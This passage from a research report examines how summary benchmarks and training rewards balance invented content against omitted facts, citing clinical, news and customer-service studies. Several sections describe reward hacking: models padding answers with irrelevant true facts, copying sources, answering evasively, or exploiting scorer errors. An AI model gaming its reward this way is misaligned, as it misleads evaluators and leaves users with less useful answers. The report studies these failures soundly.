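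A later version fixes this by comparing each summary with one that has as many facts as the average human summary. The four doctors included four facts on average, and the four heaviest weights add up to 13. A now scores 4/13, or about 0.31. B has all six facts, so it scores above 1.

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) uses a much shorter list. For each of 30 patients at Stanford's hospital, at least one senior physician read the original discharge summary and chose three facts that a good summary must not omit. Ten language models then vote on whether a new summary contains each fact and whether it contradicts any of them. The main score is the share of facts present.

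The jury agreed closely with a panel of seven physicians on whether facts were present. On summaries from one system, its kappa was 0.81, versus an average of 0.67 for a single physician against the rest of the panel. On summaries from another system, its kappa was 0.75, about the same as a single physician's. LLM judges usually struggle to notice omissions, but here they were told which fact to look for.

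When Grolleau and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a discharge summary in a single step, it included only 48% of the key facts. The share rose to 65% when the model drafted the summary from the first and last notes, revised it while reading the other notes in order, and checked it for unsupported claims. Some key facts had several parts, such as a treatment and a blood test result, so a fact may sometimes have counted as omitted when the summary lacked only one part. Across the systems they tested, contradiction rates ranged from 10% to 25% and were always lower than omission rates.

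In one contradiction, an omission distorted the patient's treatment history. The patient had switched from one blood thinner, fondaparinux, to another, apixaban, but the summary said only that the patient had started apixaban. It left out the earlier treatment and the reason for the change, both of which a later doctor might need to know.

The method has the opposite weakness to a hallucination leaderboard. If the doctor chose Mrs Hall's allergy, warfarin and X-ray as the three facts, Summary A would score 0 out of 3 and Summary B would score 3 out of 3. The method would not detect the invented smoking, because it contradicts none of the three facts, and a summary could contain a dozen such inventions and still score 3 out of 3.

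It also can't detect the omission of a fact that isn't on the list. Of the 90 facts the physicians chose, 46 concerned diagnoses and 36 changes in treatment, but only five were follow-up actions. A follow-up like Mrs Hall's X-ray would therefore rarely be tested, although missing one can be dangerous. The physicians also chose the facts from a human-written summary, so they were unlikely to list anything important that its author had left out. Grolleau and colleagues kept the list short so that busy doctors could use the method, and they recommend combining it with other checks.

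### Points for severity

All these rules treat one omission much like another, apart from the Pyramid weights. Translators often use a scheme that grades each error instead. Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, is the scheme behind the definition of omission by Lommel and colleagues. It lists addition, omission and mistranslation as separate accuracy errors, and a reviewer marks each one and decides how serious it is. In a common version, a minor error costs 1 point, a major error 5 and a critical error 25:

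$$\text{penalty}=n_{\text{minor}}+5\,n_{\text{major}}+25\,n_{\text{critical}}$$

MQM scores usually adjust the total penalty for the length of the text. The penalty for an addition or omission depends on its severity, so neither type is automatically worse. The ranking of the two summaries of Mrs Hall's note would depend on how much harm each error could do.

| Each of A's five omissions | B's one addition | A's penalty | B's penalty |
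|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Minor | 5 | 1 |
| Minor | Major | 5 | 5 |
| Minor | Critical | 5 | 25 |
| Major | Critical | 25 | 25 |

A scores better than B only if A's omissions are minor and B's addition is critical. That could happen with other documents, but not with this one. The missing penicillin allergy could be critical on its own. A would then have at least 29 penalty points, while B's single addition can add no more than 25.

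Weighting errors by severity seems the most sensible way to compare the two kinds of error, but it is the most expensive. The weights are a convention, since nothing proves that one critical error is as bad as 25 minor ones. Reviewers also disagree about severity, as they did when the doctor regraded the missing facts in Fox and colleagues' study.

### The case for leaving coverage out

The best argument for scoring only precision is that nobody has to decide which facts are key. A grader can check whether Mrs Hall's note supports "smokes" without knowing who will read the summary. But whether the summary should mention her X-ray depends on the reader, because a family doctor needs it and a researcher counting cases of pneumonia doesn't.

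This makes precision much easier to measure on a large scale. Vectara can add thousands of articles without asking anyone to list their important facts. At three facts per article, as in the work of Grolleau and colleagues, a list for its 7,700 articles would contain about 23,000 facts, and many would have to come from people with legal, medical or technical training.

Annotators may also find it easier to agree on additions and distortions. In Bao and colleagues' study, annotators judged whether summaries were consistent or contained an unwanted hallucination. After they discussed their disagreements, their agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When two clinicians reviewed OmitEHR's suggestions, only about half of the omissions confirmed by at least one of them were confirmed by both. These figures measure different things, but they fit the view that omissions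 involve an extra judgment.

The advantage is smaller than it looks, though. Agreement among Bao and colleagues' annotators, most of whom were specialists in detecting hallucinations, fell to 0.58 when questionable cases formed a third category, and it was as low as 0 in some batches before they discussed their answers. Most of the difficulty in finding omissions is in listing the key facts. Once the list exists, checking a summary against it seems no harder than detecting hallucinations, since a single physician's agreement with the Stanford panel was 0.67.

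Precision-only scoring can give a nearly empty summary, such as Summary A, a perfect score. This objection is decisive in theory, but in practice models asked for a summary usually write one. When Jacovi and colleagues disqualified evasive responses, the nine models' average scores fell by only 0.4 to 2.9 points. Their judges missed many evasive responses, so the true drops were probably larger, but evasion doesn't seem to have been a common way to get a good score.

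A summary that looks complete but lacks important facts is a more realistic problem. GPT-4o's single-step discharge summaries described the patient, the hospital stay and each medical problem, but lacked about half the facts that physicians considered essential. A reader who knew only the summaries' precision would have had no reason to suspect these omissions, and knowing their average length would have helped little.

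Precision-only scoring is defensible for a leaderboard that people use only to compare hallucination rates, but it is a poor way to choose a model for writing summaries. Leaving coverage out is also a decision about which facts matter, because it treats every missing fact as unimportant. A less laborious compromise would be to have people list a few key facts for a small sample of the articles and publish coverage next to the hallucination rate. Three facts for each of 300 articles would be only 900 facts.

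### Whether coverage changes the rankings

The usefulness test in FACTS Grounding barely changed the original ranking. Before the test disqualified any responses, Gemini 1.5 Flash led with 85.8%, ahead of an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash with 85.6%. Afterwards, Gemini 2.0 Flash led by 83.6% to 82.9%. Both gaps were well within the margin of error, and the other seven models kept their places. This isn't surprising, since the test removes only very poor responses and doesn't measure how many key facts the remaining responses contain.

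Coverage makes a much bigger difference in another part of the same suite. Cheng and colleagues also gave models about 1,500 questions about images. For each question, people listed the essential facts that a good answer should contain. A judge checked whether the response covered enough of them and, separately, whether it contradicted the listed facts, the image or common knowledge. A response had to pass both checks to count as accurate. These are the results for five of the 15 models, with their ranks among all 15:

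| Model | No contradiction | Coverage | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 65.1% (1st) | 58.8% (8th) | 41.5% (5th) |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.0% (2nd) | 58.3% (9th) | 41.8% (4th) |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% (3rd) | 59.9% (6th) | 44.1% (3rd) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8% (5th) | 67.7% (2nd) | 46.9% (1st) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% (6th) | 68.4% (1st) | 46.1% (2nd) |

OpenAI's models took the top four places for avoiding contradictions, and Google's took the top three for coverage. Across all 15 models, the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.48, so a model's place in one only roughly predicts its place in the other. GPT-5 mini ranks first on avoiding contradictions alone, but Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first when coverage is also required.

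The overall lead is less certain than the difference in style. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were 2.8 points apart on the combined score, and each figure has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. They differed more on the separate scores, by about 6 points for contradictions and 8 for coverage.

These questions were about images, so the results may not carry over to documents. The contradiction check is also more lenient than precision, because an invented detail can pass if it contradicts nothing. The coverage threshold is half of the essential facts, so a response can pass with several missing.

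The discharge summaries are closer to the tasks this report covers. Grolleau and colleagues found that the systems differed mainly in how many key facts they included, rather than how often they contradicted them. If that is typical of clinical summaries, a ranking that ignores coverage leaves out most of the differences between systems.

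## How training objectives shift the balance

Developers can use many benchmark scores to train models as well as to rank them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several summaries of the same document, a program scores each one, and training makes the model more likely to write summaries like those with the highest scores. The model may learn to leave things out if the score ignores omissions, or to add guesses if it ignores additions.

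### When to include an uncertain fact

Suppose a model could put a certain fact in a summary, but it is uncertain whether the source supports it. Let $p$ be the probability that it does, $a$ the cost of an addition and $m$ the cost of an omission. Suppose also that the fact is key if the source supports it. Including the fact then has an expected cost of $(1-p)a$, and leaving it out has an expected cost of $pm$. Including it is better when

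$$(1-p)\,a<p\,m,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{a}{a+m}$$

Suppose a model has five candidate facts, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30. If an addition and an omission are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the model should include the first four. The expected number of additions is then 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.95, and the expected number of omissions is 0.30, from the fact left out.

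| Costs | Threshold | Facts included | Expected additions | Expected omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An omission costs four times as much ($m=4a$) | 0.2 | 5 | 1.65 | 0 |
| Equal costs ($a=m$) | 0.5 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| An addition costs four times as much ($a=4m$) | 0.8 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.55 |

The threshold is the same for distortions. Suppose the source definitely gives a dose and the model has a probability $p$ of getting it right. Leaving the dose out has a penalty of $m$. A wrong dose is both an unsupported claim and a missing fact, so its penalty is $a+m$. Stating the dose has the lower expected penalty when $(1-p)(a+m)<m$, which simplifies to $p>a/(a+m)$.

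Changing the penalties only reduces one error by increasing the other, but better knowledge of the source can reduce both. Suppose a better reading of the same source changes the five probabilities to 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.06 and 0.03. The model should now include the first three facts whether the penalties are equal or higher for additions, and the expected number of errors is 0.09 additions and 0.09 omissions. Better information about the task can have a similar effect, which may be why more specific instructions reduced both errors in some of Asgari and colleagues' experiments.

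Training should push models towards whatever their reward favours, even though they don't do this calculation explicitly. The calculation also assumes a fixed list of candidate facts, but real models aren't limited to one.

### Learning to add from human summaries

Before rewards of this kind became common, developers mostly trained summarizers to imitate summaries written by people, which can teach a model to add details that aren't in the source. For example, *XSum*, a widely used collection of about 227,000 BBC articles, treats each article's opening sentence as the summary and the rest as the source. That sentence often contains details that the rest of the article doesn't repeat.

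Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators check the summaries of 500 of these articles. They found unsupported content in 76.9% of the journalists' sentences and in 73.1% to 79.3% of the summaries from four models trained to imitate those sentences. The journalists' additions were presumably true, but more than 90% of what the models added from outside the article was wrong. The models had learned to add background details but lacked the journalists' knowledge.

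Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, were more positive about such additions, finding that much of the unsupported content in summaries was true and could provide useful background. They built a detector to separate true from false additions of names and similar details. Using it as a reward made summaries more factual without making them copy more from the source. In effect, their reward sets one $a$ for true additions and another for false ones.

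### Rewarding only what the source supports

A stricter approach rewards a summary when the source entails it, meaning that the summary must be true if the source is. According to *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), researchers used an entailment score as a reward in 2018. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), Roit, Ferret and colleagues tested the idea on XSum with much larger models.

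They started with a model that had learned to imitate the BBC summaries. A separate classifier estimated the probability that the article entailed each new summary. If $y$ is the summary, the total reward was

$$R(y)=(1-\alpha)\log\Pr(\text{entailed})+\alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}(y)$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}(y)$ are the probabilities that the starting model and the model in training assign to the summary. The second term penalizes summaries that the starting model would rarely have written, so the model doesn't forget how to summarize. A larger $\alpha$ keeps it closer to its starting point.

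The table gives the results for the largest model. People rated summaries of 100 articles, and the last two columns give the percentage of their answers that were yes.

| Training | Entailed, by the classifier | Average length in tokens | Supported, by people | Salient, by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 63.9% | 21.7 | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Imitation of entailed summaries only | 74.5% | 20.7 | 31.3% | 61.3% |
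| Entailment reward, $\alpha=0.2$ | 83.2% | 20.1 | 39.0% | 70.6% |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha=0.1$ | 94.7% | 17.7 | 56.6% | 78.0% |

As the threshold calculation predicts, summaries became shorter as the reward for support became stronger. Roit and colleagues also examined 60 cases in which both a summary and the classifier's verdict on it changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model dropped a detail. For example, an early summary said that police had arrested two people on suspicion of manslaughter after a boy's death at a water park, and a later one left out the reason for the arrests. In another 13, the model replaced a detail with something broader, such as saying that astronauts had "returned to Earth" rather than that they had landed in Florida.

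But people also rated more of the shorter summaries as salient, so the model seems to have dropped mostly details that were wrong or that readers didn't need. Salience ratings don't count missing key facts, though, and a one-sentence summary has room for very few facts. The result shows that rewarding support can make a model leave out details, but it doesn't show that the summaries became less useful.

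A reward based on human preferences made summaries longer, while the entailment reward made them shorter. On a collection of Reddit posts, summaries by a model trained on people's choices between summaries averaged 37.1 tokens, compared with 27.7 for Roit and colleagues' imitation model and 26.6 for their entailment-trained model. The classifier classified 94.6% of the preference-trained model's summaries as supported, about the same as for the imitation model, compared with 99.4% for the entailment-trained model.

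### Rewarding precision, coverage or both

Three more recent studies compare rewards for precision with broader ones, but only one involves a transformation task. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), Li, Xu and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model to summarize groups of news articles or scientific abstracts. A larger model listed the main topics of each source and summary. The coverage reward measured how closely the source's topics matched some topic in the summary, and the precision reward measured how closely the summary's topics matched some topic in the source. A third reward was the harmonic mean of the two, as in F1.

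| Reward | News: coverage | News: precision | Science: coverage | Science: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 0.543 | 0.671 | 0.554 | 0.555 |
| Precision only | 0.534 | 0.682 | 0.545 | 0.578 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.542 | 0.681 | 0.558 | 0.567 |

The differences are in the expected direction, except that the harmonic mean gave slightly better coverage of the scientific abstracts than the coverage reward did. They are also very small, perhaps partly because every version had the same reward for staying near a target length, so a model couldn't improve its coverage just by writing more. The test also measures similarity of topic rather than factual support. Changing Mrs Hall's allergy from penicillin to aspirin would barely change a summary's topics, so the results are weak evidence about additions and distortions.

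The differences are much larger in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 27-billion-parameter model to answer customers' questions about a referral programme, which isn't a transformation task because the model has to look up the answer. Precision was the share of claims in the model's answer that were supported by what it had looked up. Coverage was the share of claims in a human operator's reply that also appeared in the model's answer, counting only claims the model could have verified. An LLM judge scored each version of the model on 500 conversations.

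| Reward | Text answers with a hallucination | Responses that addressed the customer's need | Responses that were text answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Coverage only | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| F1 | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |

"Hallucination" here includes additions, distortions and breaches of the company's rules for answers. Training for coverage alone made hallucinations more common than before training. Training for precision alone reduced them the most, but Stoianov and colleagues think it made the model more evasive. The model could avoid unsupported claims by replying briefly, leaving part of the question unanswered or passing the customer to a person. The drop in responses that addressed the customer's need fits this explanation. The share of text answers is weaker evidence, because it was lower than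 with F1 but still higher than before training.

The operators' replies had the same problem as the BBC summaries. About a quarter of their factual claims weren't fully supported by the information available to the model, often because operators could see customer records that the model wasn't given. When the coverage reward included these claims, the hallucination rate rose from 76.7% to 82.4%. With the F1 reward, it rose from 32.5% to 39.1%.

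Stoianov and colleagues later replaced F1 with a reward that gives precision more weight. If $P$ is precision and $C$ is coverage, its core is

$$P\,(0.3+0.7\,C)$$

Suppose the operator's reply contains four verified claims and the model's answer has three of them and no errors. The answer scores 0.825. Adding a fourth claim would raise the score to 1 if the claim is right and lower it to about 0.62 if it is unsupported, so the model should add the claim only if it is at least 54% likely to be right. With F1, the threshold is 43%.

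In a version that also rewarded looking things up and following rules, this change cut hallucinations from 17.2% to 12.3%. Responses that addressed the customer's need rose by 1.4 percentage points, and the share of text answers fell by 1.6 points. A further change replaced a general rule-following score with ten specific checks, based on experts' complaints about earlier answers, and a penalty for missing the customer's need. Hallucinations fell to 8.1%, responses that addressed the need rose from 60.5% to 70.5%, and text answers rose from 78.2% to 89.3%. The improvement in all three suggests the more specific feedback taught the model to do the task better, rather than just making it more cautious.

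### When precision doesn't make answers less detailed

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) tested the simple prediction that a model rewarded only for precision will state fewer facts. The model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, answered open questions from memory, so this isn't a transformation task either. An automatic checker split each answer into claims and searched the web for evidence. The table shows averages across six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

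| Reward | Precision | Supported facts per answer | Unsupported facts per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of supported facts | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 percentage points, and the answers contained more supported facts than before. The total number of claims fell from about 46 to 40 because the model made far fewer unsupported ones. This comparison therefore doesn't show that rewards for precision lead to shorter, less detailed answers, as Chen and colleagues say they do.

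The formula could be part of the explanation. An answer with $F$ supported facts among $T$ claims earned a reward of $F/(T+1)$ rather than $F/T$, so an answer with one correct fact and no other claims earned only 1/2. But the model could still have gained by writing much less, because an answer with five correct facts and no errors would have earned 5/6, more than the 30/41 for an answer with 30 correct facts out of 40.

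A better explanation is that the model could also raise its precision by adding true statements that had little to do with the question, since it wasn't choosing from a fixed list. When asked who Leon Wildes was in an early experiment, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The low win rate for precision alone suggests that this was a wider problem, and it got worse when the reward also counted supported facts.

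The same trick would work in a summary. In the earlier example with equal costs, the model includes four facts, and the source supports about 3.05 of them on average, so precision is roughly 76%. If the model also copies ten trivial facts that are certain to be in the source, precision rises to 13.05/14, or 93%, even though the additions and omissions are unchanged.

Selecting for precision can make a model say less. Before any reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues had their model write ten answers to each question, then trained it to imitate the most precise one. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but supported facts fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. Whether a model says less seems to depend on the training method and on how easily the model can find safe things to say.

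### Rewarding a summary that can rebuild its source

Another way to discourage omissions is to test how much of the source a reader could recover from the summary. *SumOne* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to AI agents, which need to summarize their earlier work when its record becomes too long. This is a transformation task, although the reader of the summary is another model.

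During training, a program hides a random half of the old record, in blocks of about 512 tokens. A second model, which doesn't change during training, tries to rebuild the hidden blocks from the summary and whatever remains visible. An LLM judge then compares each rebuilt block with the original. If $r_i$ is the share of block $i$ that the second model recovered and $p_i$ the share of its reconstruction that was correct, the reward for summary $S$ is

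$$R(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i+p_i)-\lambda\,\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

where $n$ is the number of hidden blocks, $|S|$ the length of the summary and $L_{\max}$ the maximum length. The idea resembles a round-trip test, but here the aim is for the summary to preserve as much as possible in limited space.

This reward worked better than asking an LLM judge to rate the summaries directly. On a test of web research, an agent scored 0.48 with summaries from the model trained on reconstruction, 0.41 with summaries from a model trained on the judge's ratings, and 0.29 with summaries from the same model before training. With the full record, it scored 0.52. On questions about long conversations, the scores were 0.47 after reconstruction training, 0.36 after training on the judge's ratings, and 0.43 before training. The score with the full record was 0.77, so the summaries evidently still lost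 a lot of information.

The advantage over direct ratings makes sense, since LLM judges often miss omissions when they read a summary as a whole. In the reconstruction test, a missing fact tends to show up as a gap or a wrong guess. But the reward doesn't favor key facts, because the program chooses the blocks at random. With hospital notes, it could reward a summary for keeping routine remarks that a doctor would leave out.

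It also controls additions only indirectly, because the precision term measures the reconstruction, not the summary. If a summary of Mrs Hall's note adds that she smokes, the claim lowers the reward only if it leads the second model to make a mistake in a hidden block. Zhang and colleagues didn't report additions and omissions in the summaries separately, so the gains could come from a reduction in either.

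### Making a missing instruction cost more

Most rewards that combine penalties for additions and omissions give them similar weight or favour precision. *PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) deliberately favours recall. Its system reads a language model's activations (the numbers inside it as it writes) and lists the instructions the model was given. The system can miss or invent instructions, much as a model rewriting a document can omit or add content, although this isn't a transformation task because there is no source document to rewrite.

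The reward is

$$R=1.0\times\text{coverage}-0.4\times\text{hallucination rate}-\text{length penalty}$$

where coverage is the share of the true instructions in the list and the hallucination rate is the share of the list's items that have no support. Suppose there are five true instructions and the list so far has four of them and nothing else. A correct fifth item would add 1/5, or 0.20, to the reward, while an unsupported one would subtract 0.4 × 1/5, or 0.08. The system should therefore include an item if it has more than about a 29% chance of being right.

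Gressel and colleagues give a practical reason for these weights. Their system is meant to help people monitor AI agents, which may receive malicious instructions hidden in a web page or email. If the system leaves an instruction off its list, nobody sees the failure, whereas people who check the list can see an invented item. But reviewers can also miss visible errors, as they did with the AI-drafted replies to patients. The case for unequal weights is therefore stronger when someone will investigate each item.

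Reinforcement learning with this reward raised average coverage from 69.1% to 76.7% and lowered the hallucination rate from 3.7% to 2.0%. The largest gain was on prompts with hidden malicious instructions, where coverage rose from 53.1% to 68.5% and the hallucination rate fell from 8.6% to 4.8%. The system became better at the task despite the low threshold for including an item. The only comparison is with the system before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether the particular weights of 1.0 and 0.4 mattered.

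### How models exploit these rewards

Besides stating irrelevant truths, a model rewarded only for support can score well by saying very little or by copying. In Roit and colleagues' study, the smallest model, with 220 million parameters, learned to write summaries half as long as the journalists'. The larger models' average length changed only slightly with the same settings. Maynez and colleagues had warned that copying a document's first sentence would always satisfy an entailment score. When Li and colleagues tried one such measure on news summaries, it sometimes scored the human-written summaries below model summaries that closely followed the source's first paragraph.

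The model can also exploit the scoring program's mistakes. Roit and colleagues' classifier labeled 94.7% of the best model's summaries as supported, but people accepted only 56.6%. Of 39 summaries that people rejected, 28 had small additions such as a name, a number or a job title. One called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, a title the article didn't mention. The classifier had missed most of these errors, so the reward didn't penalize them.

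A reward for coverage alone favours including more claims, since an extra claim can raise the score but never lower it. The best strategy is to copy the whole source, or to guess freely when the source isn't available.

Combining the two closes these loopholes but can leave others. Under Gressel and colleagues' reward, a system could lower its hallucination rate by repeating correct instructions in different words, making the unsupported items a smaller share of the list. It could also merge many instructions into one item to reduce the risk of a penalty. Stoianov and colleagues' bonus for looking things up reduced hallucinations from 32.5% to 26.7% at a weight of 0.2, but only to 30.7% at 0.4. They capped the total reward at 1, so a larger bonus may have let answers reach the maximum without being as accurate or complete.

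### What length penalties do

Most of these loopholes change the length of the output, so researchers often add a penalty for length. The simplest version charges for each extra fact. If including a fact costs $\ell$ in addition to the risk of an error, the threshold becomes

$$p>\frac{a+\ell}{a+m}$$

When additions and omissions each carry a penalty of 1, adding a length penalty of 0.2 raises the threshold in the five-fact example from 0.5 to 0.6. The model now leaves out the fact whose probability is 0.55, so expected additions fall from 0.95 to 0.50 and expected omissions rise from 0.30 to 0.85. A length penalty therefore has much the same effect as a larger penalty for additions, even if its only purpose is to keep summaries short.

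Zhang and colleagues had to penalize length because a longer summary makes the source easier to rebuild. They got the best results with a weight of $\lambda=0.1$, which deducts only 0.1 from a possible score of 2 for a summary of the maximum length. Summaries became unnecessarily long at 0.01 and lost useful information at 0.2 or 0.5.

Li and colleagues instead rewarded summaries for being close to a target length. If $L$ is the summary's length and $L_{\text{target}}$ the target, the length reward is

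$$\exp\left(-\frac{|L_{\text{target}}-L|}{L_{\text{target}}}\right)$$

A summary of exactly the target length gets a length score of 1, one half as long gets 0.61, and one twice as long gets 0.37. In trials of earlier versions, some summaries were up to five times the target length. A target like this prevents both very short and very long summaries. But if every document has the same target, the model will probably omit more from the longer ones.

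Gressel and colleagues based the permitted list length on the number of true instructions. A list can have between half and one and a half times that many items without a penalty, and each item outside that range adds a penalty of 0.15. For six instructions, a list of three to nine items has no penalty, while an empty list has a penalty of 0.45. This method works only in training, where the true number is known, and a model can still merge two instructions into one item.

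Researchers can also control for length when they choose training examples. In one method, Chen and colleagues trained the model on pairs of answers, one more precise than the other. The more precise answer was often shorter because it left out false claims, so the model could have learned just to write less. To prevent this, they used only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%. Matching the lengths didn't keep the answers useful, however. GPT-4o rated the resulting model's answers better than the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

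### What is known about commercial models

None of these studies reports the weights that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use to train their leading commercial models. The models in these studies were mostly small, with between 220 million and 27 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently to the same reward. Roit and colleagues' smallest model, for instance, exploited a reward that their larger models didn't.

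A commercial model may be trained without an explicit penalty for each type of error. Chen and colleagues note that developers have traditionally used human preferences as the reward when training models to follow general instructions. The penalties for additions and omissions then depend on which outputs people prefer. If people rarely notice that a summary has left something out, their choices will penalize omissions too little. If plausible details impress them, their choices may even reward additions.

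It is also hard to infer the weights from a model's behaviour. Different rewards could explain why OpenAI's and Google's models had different strengths on the FACTS image questions, but so could different training data or a preference for longer answers. Instructions can also shift the balance after training. When Stoianov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check and revise its own draft replies to customers, its hallucination rate fell from 17.5% to 15.8%, but the share of responses that addressed the customer's need fell too, from 86.0% to 82.9%.
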